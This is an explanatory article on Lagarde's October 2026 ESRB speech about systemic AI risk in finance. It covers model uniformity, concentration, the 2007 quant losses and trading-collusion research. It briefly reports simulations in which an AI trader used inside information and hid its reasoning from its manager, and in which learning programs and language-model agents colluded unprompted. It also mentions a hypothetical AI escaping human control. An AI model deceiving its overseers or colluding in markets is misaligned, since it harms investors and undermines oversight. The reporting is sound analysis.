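# Lagarde's October 2026 call to anticipate system-wide AI risk and cooperate globally

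## What did Lagarde argue on 1 October 2026?

Christine Lagarde is President of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. As ECB President, she also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the European Union body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. On 1 October 2026 she opened the ESRB's annual conference in Frankfurt with a speech about artificial intelligence (AI), published by the ECB as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). She argued that AI is creating risks in financial markets, cybersecurity and geopolitics, and that policymakers must anticipate how those risks could affect the whole system. She added that managing the most powerful models will require governments worldwide to cooperate.

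Most of the detail comes from two news accounts. *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, published by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, on the day of the speech, covers her argument through to the call for global cooperation. Any English wording taken from it is a translation from Turkish. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), published by The Brussels Times a day later, includes more of her examples and figures but dates the speech to Wednesday rather than Thursday, 1 October.

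### The occasion and the institution

The ESRB turned fifteen in 2026 and called the conference, its tenth, "ESRB@15: may you stay forever young". The ESRB (2026) scheduled 15 minutes for the welcome address, which Lagarde gave as the board's Chair. The other sessions covered how the EU's financial system had changed since the global financial crisis, and its next fifteen years. None of their titles mentions AI, which suggests that she chose the subject herself. The most closely related session was a Friday panel on emerging threats, many of which, according to the programme, originate outside traditional financial business.

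Lagarde has held both posts since November 2019. She previously ran the International Monetary Fund for eight years and was France's economy and finance minister from 2007 to 2011, according to the ESRB's *Tenth annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), so she was in government when the financial crisis hit. Her interest in AI centres on the risk of crises. In June, she warned that financial crises, not technology, destroy jobs and savings, as Stan (2026) reported in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*.

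The ESRB exists to watch for systemic risk, the risk that disruption in the financial system spreads widely enough to do serious harm to the economy. A bank can fail and wipe out its shareholders without causing a systemic event, as long as other banks keep lending and payments keep clearing.

This difference corresponds to two kinds of oversight. Microprudential supervision aims to keep each individual bank, insurer or fund sound, and the ECB does this work for the euro area's largest banks. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. A microprudential supervisor might ask whether a given bank could cope if its AI supplier went down for a week, while a macroprudential supervisor would want to know how many other banks use the same supplier.

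The ESRB is a macroprudential body. Central Banking's *‘Unpredictable’ risk driven by AI, geopolitics* describes it as overseeing macro-level risks across Europe, working closely with the European Commission, national banking and market authorities, and the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). It works mainly by issuing warnings and recommendations.

AI is a fairly new subject for a macroprudential body. Opening the same conference two years earlier, Lagarde (2024), in *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*, said that macroprudential policy had traditionally focused on bank stability, particularly on real estate booms and busts. Central Banking reported that she also said AI creates new vulnerabilities. In another ESRB speech, in Brussels in December 2025, her worries included high valuations of US technology companies, hedge funds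 that rely on borrowed money, and the opacity of private markets. Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025) records her conclusion that authorities need a system-wide perspective, fewer gaps in regulation and reliable data. The October 2026 speech applies that system-wide perspective to AI.

### From widespread use to growing autonomy

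Lagarde started from how common the technology has become. About 90% of the euro area's significant banks (broadly, those large enough for the ECB to supervise directly) already use generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. The Brussels Times also cites a survey in which seven in ten EU securities market firms expected to increase their investment in AI.

Figures like these measure how many firms use AI, not how much depends on it. A bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets a model decide who gets a loan. Lagarde seems to have been aware of this, because she next discussed how much firms let the systems do. Most current uses, she said, involve limited autonomy, but AI agents have begun to take on more discretion. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction. An agent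 told to reduce a fund's exposure to the dollar, for example, might work out for itself which trades to place and in what order.

The other technical term in her argument is the frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "Frontier" describes how capable a model is, while "agent" describes how much people have delegated to a system. A firm can build an agent on an old, mediocre model, or use a frontier model only to draft letters. Her concern about markets is chiefly about delegation, while her concern about Europe's access to AI is about capability, since the most capable models come from very few places. Cyberattacks involve both, because an attacker gains most from a highly skilled system that can work through a long task unattended.

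The figure Lagarde gave suggests that delegation to AI has not gone very far in finance. In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Even that is a generous count, because it includes semi-autonomous systems and systems that only recommend trades to a person. But it counts firms, not money, so a few very large managers could matter more than 5% suggests.

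### The three areas of risk

According to Anadolu Ajansı, Lagarde argued that AI agents acting independently of human oversight could amplify market shocks and lead to manipulated or distorted prices. On manipulation, she cited two studies, both done in simulations. In one, an AI model in the role of a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In the other, AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

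AI agents can also amplify shocks while working exactly as their owners intended. The Brussels Times points to a warning from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, the group of academics who advise the board, about many firms relying on the same or similar AI models, so that their errors and reactions coincide. This can be called model uniformity. If a hundred funds consult models that respond to a piece of bad news in the same way, they will tend to sell the same assets in the same hour, and prices will fall further than the news warranted.

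On **cyber resilience**, the ability of firms to withstand and recover from attacks on their computer systems, Lagarde argued that AI agents could get past existing defences. She cited a test of real models against a simulated target, in which the latest frontier models completed every step of a 32-step attack that models from late 2025 could complete only in part.

The news accounts also differ on the speed of attacks. Anadolu Ajansı reported Lagarde as saying that AI has already cut the time it takes to find and exploit weaknesses from weeks to hours. According to The Brussels Times, the ESRB said that as AI improves, attackers who now need weeks to turn a first exploit into widespread automated attacks might need only hours. The Brussels Times account is safer to rely on because it specifies which interval is meant and presents the change as a forecast, not as something that has already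 happened.

In October she seems to have presented the three areas without ranking them. On 20 November, however, she told the European Banking Congress, also in Frankfurt, that the biggest immediate challenge for finance may be the cyber threat, which increasingly sophisticated AI agents are making worse, as Folha de S.Paulo's *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA são sua* (2026) reported.

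**Geopolitics.** The most advanced models come mainly from the United States and China, and Lagarde warned that rising tension could suddenly cut off Europe's access to them. She cited an event from June 2026, when a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost both. Access to one, a general-use model, returned some weeks later, but the other remained open only to organisations the US administration had vetted.

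The June episode is good evidence that customers can lose access at short notice for reasons unrelated to them. It does not show whether losing access would damage the financial system, and neither news account reports Lagarde claiming that it did in June.

### Where the risks meet

Lagarde's reported speech contains one explicit link between the areas. She said agents are gaining discretion in tasks that include both trading strategies and identifying weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on. The second task is cybersecurity work on market infrastructure. A skill that helps an exchange find and repair a flaw in its own software would also help an intruder who wanted to halt trading. It might even help a trading agent, if exploiting the flaw were profitable and nobody had told the agent not to. That last possibility is an extrapolation, but it shows why someone responsible for the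 whole system would be reluctant to treat market risk and cyber risk separately.

Anadolu Ajansı suggests more broadly that all three risks arise from the technology's autonomy. This explanation fits markets and cyberattack well but geopolitics less well, because a bank that used AI only as a passive tool would still be in difficulty if the tool suddenly became unavailable. Autonomy does make the loss worse, because once an agent has run a process for a year or two, the people who used to run it may have moved to other jobs, leaving nobody to take over while the bank looks for a replacement.

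Concentration is arguably a better candidate for the common root. If most firms rely on a few frontier models, they may react alike to a shock, an attacker who learns to fool one model can fool it everywhere, and a single government's order can cut off many users at once. All these premises are in the speech or in the ESRB warnings reported alongside it. The accounts do not show Lagarde combining them this way, so the argument is best treated as a reconstruction of her case.

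### What she asked for

Lagarde's central demand in the speech was that policymakers need to anticipate risks to the financial system as a whole if the financial sector is to use AI safely. She assumed that finance will keep adopting AI, and the coverage does not report her asking anyone to slow down.

Lagarde argued for anticipating AI risks rather than waiting to respond to them, partly because the growth of AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. If regulators cannot see a risk building, they may not be able to respond in time. Her figures also suggest a second reason, which is that autonomous trading is still too rare to provide much real-world evidence of the harm it could do at scale, and the most convincing evidence would be a crisis. On this reading, the 5% figure supports her case because it means there is still time to prepare.

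A sceptic could fairly object that this argument is hard to refute, because it supports acting now whether few or many firms use autonomous agents. The call to act is of little use without some account of which risks to prepare for and what would count as evidence that a feared risk was not materialising.

Her reported specific requests were narrower than her central demand and all concerned cyberattacks. She repeated the ESRB's warning that the defences around critical financial systems need review and updating as frontier AI changes the threat. She also wanted authorities to ensure that firms plan timely responses, and that they work together where an attack could spread across the sector. The coverage includes no comparably concrete requests about trading agents or the loss of access to models.

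Lagarde called the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes stricter rules on riskier uses of AI, an important step, but said that dealing with increasingly powerful frontier models will require global cooperation. Her point about geopolitics partly explains why a European law would not be enough. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot decide what American and Chinese companies build for use at home or oblige the US government to keep allowing exports.

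Lagarde cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that humanity's future is a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it. Anadolu Ajansı links the citation to her appeal for global cooperation. The remark comes at the end of the chapter on AI in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after Hawking's death. Just before it, Hawking argues that with technologies as powerful as nuclear weapons and advanced AI, people should plan ahead and get things right the first time, because they may not have a second chance.

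Lagarde uses the remark to support two points, though it has no weight as evidence about banks or markets and she did not need it to have any. The first is that the problem is one of timing. Rule-makers who wait for proof are already falling behind, which is why she calls for anticipation. The second is that the problem extends beyond Europe. European authorities are responsible for financial stability in Europe, but a race that decides everyone's future gives rival governments a reason to talk to each other.

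She cited the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their nuclear capabilities and worked against the spread of nuclear weapons while still competing. She had already called in June for AI governance modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, as Stan reported.

Lagarde's sharpest remark was that the United States, which leads in AI, would be short-sighted to regard a global agreement as a way to slow it down. She was referring to a race between countries, which one of them could win even if everyone loses the race Hawking described. She countered the temptation to keep racing with two interests she thinks all the competitors share, protecting critical systems and keeping the technology away from malicious actors. In the published accounts, she does not say which limits the competitors should accept or who would check compliance.

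## Why can the system be at risk when every firm looks safe?

Lagarde's call to watch the whole system assumes that a supervisor could examine every bank, insurer and fund in Europe, find each one sound, and still miss a developing crisis. Her audience at the ESRB already accepted this premise, which is much older than AI. It comes from the way firms affect one another when they trade, borrow and lend.

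### Costs that fall on somebody else

Suppose a fund has borrowed to buy shares, and the shares fall. The manager sells some of them and repays part of the loan. This is prudent, since the fund now owes less and is less likely to fail. But the sale also pushes the share price down a little, which leaves everyone else who owns the shares slightly poorer. The manager doesn't bear their losses and so has no reason to take them into account. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the usual example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing.

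One fund's sale barely moves the price, but if a hundred funds own the same shares and sell for the same reason, the price drops a long way. The remaining loans then look riskier, lenders demand more cash, and the funds have to sell again. Each manager has done what a careful supervisor of that one fund would recommend, but together they have caused the loss they all wanted to avoid. Seeing this coming and refusing to sell wouldn't help one manager much, because the others' sales would still push the price down and the fund would still owe the money.

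In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) also trace systemic risk to externalities. They add that two features of the financial system encourage firms to take too much risk. The owners of a limited company cannot lose more than they invested, and public safety nets such as deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans absorb some of the losses beyond that. Depositors who know the state will repay them have little reason to check what their bank does with the money.

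Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors, have no insured depositors, so their losses in August 2007 show how selling affects prices when deposit insurance plays no part.

### The quant funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the industry's history lost large sums within a few days. They were "quant" funds, which used statistical models to choose their trades. Most were market-neutral, meaning that they bought shares they expected to do well and bet against a similar value of shares they expected to do badly, so that a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancelled out. Such a fund typically held several hundred positions at once, in shares traded on major exchanges. An examiner of a single fund would look at its diversification, its hedging and how easily it could sell its holdings,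 and these funds seemed to be in good shape on all three.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August the funds lost heavily, although share and bond markets as a whole moved little and no other type of hedge fund reported major losses. On Thursday the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by nearly 3%, and most of the funds lost money again. On Friday much of the price movement that had hurt them reversed, but many funds had cut their positions while they were losing money, so they missed part of the recovery. Press reports put losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%.

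David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. Several are too unlikely to be bad luck, so the risk models must have been badly wrong about what could happen.

Khandani and Lo think one or more large holders set off the losses by selling a quant portfolio in a hurry. The seller was probably a multi-strategy fund, or a bank's own trading desk, that needed cash after losing money on mortgage-related debt. The sales moved prices against every portfolio that resembled the first one. Other funds then sold to reduce their borrowing, which moved prices further, so losses could spread without any fund's algorithm malfunctioning. The portfolios that overlapped most with the one being sold lost the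 most, and they belonged to funds that had built them using similar methods.

The funds had also become more fragile over the years, through choices that made sense to each of them. As more money went into the same strategies, returns fell, and managers who wanted to keep offering investors the same returns had to borrow more. Khandani and Lo tested the idea on a simple, publicly known strategy that buys yesterday's worst-performing shares and bets against yesterday's best. The strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when several large bond-trading funds got into trouble. Its performance then worsened year by year, until the unusually large losses of August 2007.

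In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July, with a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August. They also found that market-makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, seem to have put less money at risk from 8 August. With fewer willing buyers, each sale would have moved prices further.

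Both papers stress that all of this evidence is indirect, since the funds' actual positions were not available, and both call their explanation tentative. Friday's rebound is good evidence for it, because prices would have had less reason to recover so quickly if investors had discovered something bad about the companies themselves.

In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. But a year later they thought that even the firms directly involved might not have fully understood their surroundings. They cite an analyst, Rothman, who concluded that the funds' risk models had mostly understated the danger because they made no allowance for quant funds "creating our own contagion". Each fund had treated the market as separate from itself, even though similar funds had become a large part of it.

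The 2007 losses fell mainly on hedge fund investors, and much of the price movement reversed within days, so the episode was not a systemic event on its own. It is good evidence that when firms use similar methods, one seller's problem can spread to the others, but much weaker evidence about how much damage this could do to the wider economy.

### Twenty forecasters

A small calculation shows why examining firms one at a time can miss system-wide risk. Suppose n firms each forecast the return on the same asset. Their forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the variance of each firm's error (the average of its squared errors) is s². Let r be the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

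The average error across all the firms affects the market price. If firms trade on their forecasts, one that is too optimistic buys from one that is too pessimistic, and their mistakes roughly cancel out. Only the error they share moves the price.

The average error is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To get its variance, add the n individual variances, each equal to s², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different firms, each equal to rs². Then divide the total by n². This gives:

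Variance of the average error = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

With twenty firms and unrelated errors, the variance is 0.05s². With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.81s², about sixteen times as much. The typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, is about four times as large. Twenty firms with errors this closely correlated offset each other's mistakes about as well as 1.2 independent firms would.

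Each firm's own error has variance s² in both cases, so a supervisor who examined all twenty separately, however thoroughly, would get the same results. The supervisor can find the correlation only by comparing firms. Adding firms would not help much, because the variance of the average error falls only towards rs² as n grows.

The same formula shows why firms might choose to put themselves in this position. Suppose the twenty firms start with independent models, and a vendor offers them all a new one whose error variance is 20% lower. Each firm becomes more accurate by switching, and anyone supervising that firm alone should be pleased. But if they all switch and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error rises about thirteenfold, from 0.05s² to about 0.65s². To leave the system no worse off, the shared model's error variance would have to be about one-sixteenth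 of the old models'.

The 0.8 is illustrative and doesn't come from measuring any real AI model. The formula also treats all firms as equally large and leaves out the borrowing and forced selling that made 2007 so much worse. It probably understates the danger in one respect, because models can disagree on ordinary days and agree in a panic. A supervisor who estimated r from a few calm years might therefore get a value that is too low for a panic.

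### How AI could feed systemic risk

In their report for the Advisory Scientific Committee, Cecchetti and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI. They start with five sources of systemic risk that exist with or without it:

- **Liquidity mismatch.** A bank's depositors can withdraw their money today, but the bank has lent it out for years. This works until depositors begin to doubt the bank and all want their money at once.
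- **Common exposure.** Many firms are vulnerable to the same shock, as the quant funds were.
- **Interconnectedness.** Firms owe money to one another, so one failure can spread along a chain or outwards from a large firm at the centre.
- **Lack of substitutability.** A critical service has very few suppliers. An example is the faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 (the report misdates it to 2025), which disabled millions of Windows devices worldwide.
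- **Leverage and procyclicality.** Borrowing makes booms and busts feed on themselves, because rising prices make it easier to borrow and falling prices force borrowers to sell.

They then list eleven existing features of AI and explain which of the five sources each could make worse. The table follows their order.

| Feature of AI | What could go wrong | Sources of risk it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Users and authorities cannot tell what a complex system is doing | All five |
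| Concentration and entry barriers | Many firms depend on a few providers and find it costly to switch | All except leverage |
| Model uniformity | Firms with similar models make the same mistakes and react alike | Four, including common exposure, liquidity mismatch and leverage |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Good results in good times lead people to trust AI with tasks it cannot do well | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch, lack of substitutability |
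| Speed | Firms react faster, and a harmful process becomes harder to stop | Common exposure, interconnectedness, leverage |
| Opacity and concealment | People use AI to hide what they are doing | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch |
| Malicious uses | Criminals or hostile states defraud, manipulate or attack | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch |
| Hallucinations and misinformation | Many investors act on the same false but plausible output | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |
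| Dependence on past data | Models underrate rare events, so firms take too much risk | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling makes a widely used tool unusable | Lack of substitutability |
| Inscrutability | An unexplained surprise makes users abandon positions based on AI | Liquidity mismatch |

Two further features are hypothetical. AI could become self-aware and escape human control, and people could come to rely on AI so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves. The authors think either could add to every source of systemic risk except leverage.

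The main text orders the features by how many sources of risk each one feeds. The authors say explicitly that this order does not measure intensity, so a feature that feeds two sources could be more dangerous than one that feeds four. The executive summary, however, presents the features "in order of importance". According to a footnote, the summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, and the authors then edited it extensively. It is unclear from the footnote who wrote the phrase about importance. *AI and systemic risk*, a shorter article by the same authors (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues), gives the same list without that phrase.

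The main text is a better guide than the table. Malicious use contributes to only three sources in the table, but one successful attack on a payment system could do more harm than a great deal of mild uniformity. The links are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and they describe their list of features as speculative and incomplete. The table is more useful for showing how harm could spread than as a ranking.

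Model uniformity is the feature closest to the quant funds' experience. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that if many firms rely on one model or data source, a flaw or a corrupted update could make them all fail together. Traditional stress tests would not capture this risk well, because they map which banks owe money to which others. Lagarde raised a similar worry at the ESRB's 2024 conference, where she said extensive uptake of AI could increase the potential for herding, according to MNI's *Macropru Policy To Evolve As AI Grows*.

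Concentration is a different problem from similarity between models, although the two often occur together. If twenty banks ran quite different models on one company's computers, an outage there would stop all the models. If the banks instead bought from twenty suppliers that had trained their models on much the same data, no single outage would stop them all, but the banks might still all sell at once. The quant funds were closer to the second case.

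Concentration seems likely to last. Pablo Hernández de Cos heads the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In a September 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, he said that most of the AI supply chain has high fixed costs and large economies of scale and scope, which favour a small number of very large firms.

### Would firms really behave alike?

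A bank that buys a general-purpose model rarely uses it unchanged. The bank may train the model further on its own data, write its own instructions and leave the final decision to its staff. The models also give varying answers to the same question. Firms should therefore be less alike than the number of suppliers suggests.

Adaptation makes the system safer only to the extent that it corrects the error the firms share. Each firm's error has a common part, which comes from the shared model, and a part of its own. With a correlation of 0.8, the common part has a variance of 0.8s² and the firm's own part 0.2s². Across twenty firms, the separate parts mostly cancel out and add only 0.01s² to the variance of the average error, while the common part remains. If adaptation gives each firm new errors of its own, raising the variance of its own part to 0.8s², the correlation between firms falls from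 0.8 to 0.5, but the variance of the average error rises slightly, from 0.81s² to 0.84s².

The quant funds kept their models secret from one another, but many still ended up with similar portfolios because they had worked from similar methods. Firms using AI could make shared mistakes in the same way. Some people will catch these mistakes, and Cecchetti and colleagues present evidence that asset managers mostly use AI to support human decisions. But Cecchetti and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed advice they knew came from AI even when it conflicted with other information they had.

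A more serious objection is that AI could make investors less alike. Cheap analysis might let a small fund study data that only the largest could afford before, or try strategies that nobody had the staff for. Some economists also expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues dismiss this, arguing that it holds only in perfect markets. That seems too quick, because better information can improve prices in imperfect markets too.

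People already herd without AI. Financiers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. AI should therefore be compared with the investors it would assist or replace, rather than with investors whose errors are independent. If AI raised the correlation between twenty investors' errors from 0.5 to 0.6, the variance of their average error would rise by about 18%. That would deserve a supervisor's attention, but it is much smaller than the sixteenfold increase produced by raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8. The case for alarm about uniformity depends heavily on how correlated investors' errors already are, which the report does not estimate.

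### Could rules for individual firms be enough?

Supervisors can already limit how much a bank borrows and how much it lends to any one borrower, and require it to hold capital against losses. Rules like these would have helped in 2007, because funds with less debt would have had less need to sell, and the first sale would have done less damage to the other funds. Cecchetti and colleagues accept much of this and think that existing tools, once adjusted, will probably be sufficient. But they also write that provider concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for keeping firms sound.

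The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates the size of a shared mistake from firms' ability to survive it. Capital and limits on borrowing help firms survive the mistake but don't make it less widely shared. Limits on lending to a single borrower don't take into account how many banks use the same model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for critical IT suppliers, but Cecchetti and colleagues see it as a way to keep those suppliers running, not to address the systemic risks they create.

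A supervisor could go further and require every bank to split its work between two AI models, so that none depended on a single supplier. Each bank would then pass an inspection for concentration. But if all twenty banks chose the same two models, their errors could be almost as correlated as before, and inspecting the banks one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

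## How strong is the evidence that AI agents could destabilise markets?

An AI model shared by several banks can distort market prices only if it influences what they buy and sell. The surveys that match Lagarde's figures suggest that few firms use AI in this way. Research on AI trading relies almost entirely on simulations, which show several ways agents could do harm but not how likely any of them is in a real market.

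### Where the adoption figures come from

Neither news account of the speech gives a source for the figure that about 90% of significant euro area banks use generative AI, but it probably comes from the ECB's own supervisory work. In March 2026 the consultancy iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) summarised a speech by Pedro Machado of the ECB's supervisory arm, who said over 85% of large supervised banks used some form of AI. Generative AI is only one form, so the two figures are consistent if nearly every bank with AI now has a generative tool, or if more banks adopted AI between March and October.

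A much smaller share of banks use AI to score borrowers' creditworthiness, which is a more important use. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI this way. Those ten made up about 67% of the significant banks that reported such uses in production, which implies a total of about fifteen, out of the more than one hundred significant banks the ECB supervises.

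A bank that doesn't use AI agents to trade, or use AI at all, can still be exposed to AI through its borrowers. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature the ECB published on 18 November, covers adoption in the real economy as well as in finance. In the same month, ECB Banking Supervision warned in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that growing debt among AI-related firms, along with stress in private credit, could eventually hurt banks.

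The claim that seven in ten EU securities firms expect to invest more in AI matches a survey by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. ESMA and national authorities collected 728 responses in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a webinar presentation, gives two results for the same question. On one slide, 50% of firms plan to increase their investment by 2027, 20% plan to maintain it and 30% don't know. On a later slide, 70% plan an increase. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026) also gives the 70% figure, citing ESMA's article on the survey.

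Leaving out the firms that didn't know might explain the gap, since 50 out of the remaining 70 is 71%. Adding the firms that planned to maintain their investment to those that planned to increase it also gives 70%, but then "increase" would be the wrong word. Either way, only half of all respondents said they would invest more.

The sample also represents European finance poorly. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while Germany supplied only ten responses and Luxembourg, the EU's largest fund centre, five. At least 63% of the firms had fewer than 50 staff, and small firms use much less AI than large ones. Among firms with more than 250 staff, 96% used AI or planned to. The survey therefore probably understates how much of the market's money is held by firms that use AI.

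The survey is more useful on what firms do with AI. Firms described 836 uses, about half of them still in development. The most common were drafting, summarising, processing data and writing code. Only 13 involved algorithmic or high-frequency trading, and another 41 involved managing portfolio risk, choosing portfolios or giving automated advice. The counts are incomplete because the survey asked each firm for no more than three principal uses, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. A large bank with many AI projects might therefore have left out those used in trading.

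About 17% of the uses involved agents, mostly for internal work, and firms rated 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. Lagarde's 5% figure for asset managers counts firms instead of uses and seems to come from another source. The wording of her figure matches a February 2026 survey of 131 asset managers worldwide, described in Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026).

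Five per cent of 131 is six or seven firms. Even if Mercer had drawn the 131 at random from all the world's asset managers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Mercer is a consultancy that researches managers for investors, so respondents also had some reason to present their use of AI favourably. The survey gives clearer evidence of the trend than of the current level, since 91% planned to use more AI within a year. Yet only 8% reported measurably better returns from it, so the others may have little reason to hurry to hand over trading decisions.

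Asset managers are only part of the market, however. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. That seems high for machine learning alone, since estimates of this size usually cover all algorithmic trading, including programs that follow fixed rules. But it shows that software already places most orders. General-purpose agents that decide what to trade and why are still rare. Much of the research that worries central bankers is about narrower learning programs, which have been moving into trading for years.

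### How trading programs can learn not to compete

Suppose two traders each discover that a share is worth €12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares bought push the price up by €1, and both traders pay the final price. A trader who buys more earns the profit on more shares but raises the price both traders pay for all their shares.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
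|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | €8 | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | €6 | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| A cheats | 4,500 | 3,000 | €7.50 | €20,250 | €13,500 |

When both traders compete, neither can do better by changing only its own order. They earn more if both hold back, though each could then earn even more by cheating. Other investors lose out because the price moves only halfway to the share's true value, instead of two-thirds of the way. Holding back therefore has the same effect as collusion, whether or not the traders agreed to it. It should collapse in a single round, and can last only if the traders meet repeatedly and cheating has consequences.

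The collusion research Lagarde cited appears to be Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), which puts learning programs into a richer version of this game. It adapts economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. A few informed speculators know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and another group of investors responds to the price but has no inside knowledge. A market-maker sees only the total of the orders and sets a price, trying to match the asset's value and avoid holding too much of it. The next round begins with a new value.

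Dou, Goldstein and Ji first worked out when rational speculators could sustain collusion in this market. They then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation it can distinguish. After each round it updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

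New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + discounted value of the best action next round)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often as the simulation goes on. The programs start with no information about markets, cannot send each other messages, and are not instructed to cooperate. They still traded less aggressively and earned more than would be expected under competition.

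The programs reached this result in two ways. In the first, they learned to use the price as a signal. In the example above, a price rise of €7.50 instead of €6 shows that somebody has cheated. If the other program responds by trading aggressively for a while, both earn less, and each learns that cheating is unprofitable. This works only when noise trading is light, because otherwise the programs can't tell whether cheating or noise trading moved the price. It also requires that prices don't already reflect information too efficiently.

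The second route needs no punishment. Suppose noise traders buy 5,000 shares in the same round, adding another €5 to the price. The trader who bought 4,500 shares now loses €2,250, while a trader who had stuck to 3,000 would have made €3,000. On a day when noise traders sell, the larger order would do much better. But a program that rates the larger order poorly after a bad day may stop placing it and never correct its low estimate. If all the programs learn in this lopsided way, they become too cautious, which raises profits for all of them. This route matters most when noise is heavy or prices are efficient, the conditions in which the first route fails.

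Regulators investigating the first kind of collusion could look for retaliation after a price move, but the second kind involves none. To prove collusion under competition law, they generally need to show an agreement between firms, and neither kind involves one.

In the simulations, collusion made prices less informative about the asset's value and the market less liquid, so a given order moved the price further. Dou, Goldstein and Ji measured profits on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the level under perfect collusion), and the programs scored between the two. Even a high score can correspond to a modest gain, since in the two-trader example perfect collusion raises profits one-eighth above the competitive level.

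The number of informed traders matters too. With ten instead of two, competition would move the price by about €10.90 of the €12, so collusion would do more damage. But it would be much harder to sustain, because cheating would triple a trader's profit for the round, compared with raising it by an eighth when there are two traders. Collusion therefore seems most likely in assets that only a few specialists trade.

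The study is mainly evidence about competition, and only indirectly about stability. The effects it describes do not amount to a crash, but prices that reflect less information harm investors and the companies that raise money from them, and an illiquid market is more fragile when someone has to sell quickly.

### Do simple learners stand in for today's agents?

Q-learning programs are convenient for research because anyone can inspect the table and see what the program has learned, but they are not much like AI agents built on language models. Q-learning programs need an enormous number of rounds to settle on a strategy, in a market whose rules stay the same. A real trading firm would lose a great deal of money while such a program experimented, and the market would have changed long before it finished. Firms can train programs in simulations first, but then what the programs learn depends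 on how good the simulation is. The programs in the basic experiment also shared one design, whereas real competitors don't usually know what kind of program their rivals use.

The first of these objections does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents built on language models set prices for competing products in a simulated market. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without long training or any instruction to collude. Their written reasoning suggested that they were avoiding a price war. Small differences in the wording of their instructions, which a manager might think harmless, changed how far prices rose.

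*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) uses a market closer to a stock exchange. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when the offers meet. Language models played the sellers, and they colluded more when they could talk to one another. Some models colluded more readily than others, and pressure from supervisors in the scenario also changed their behaviour.

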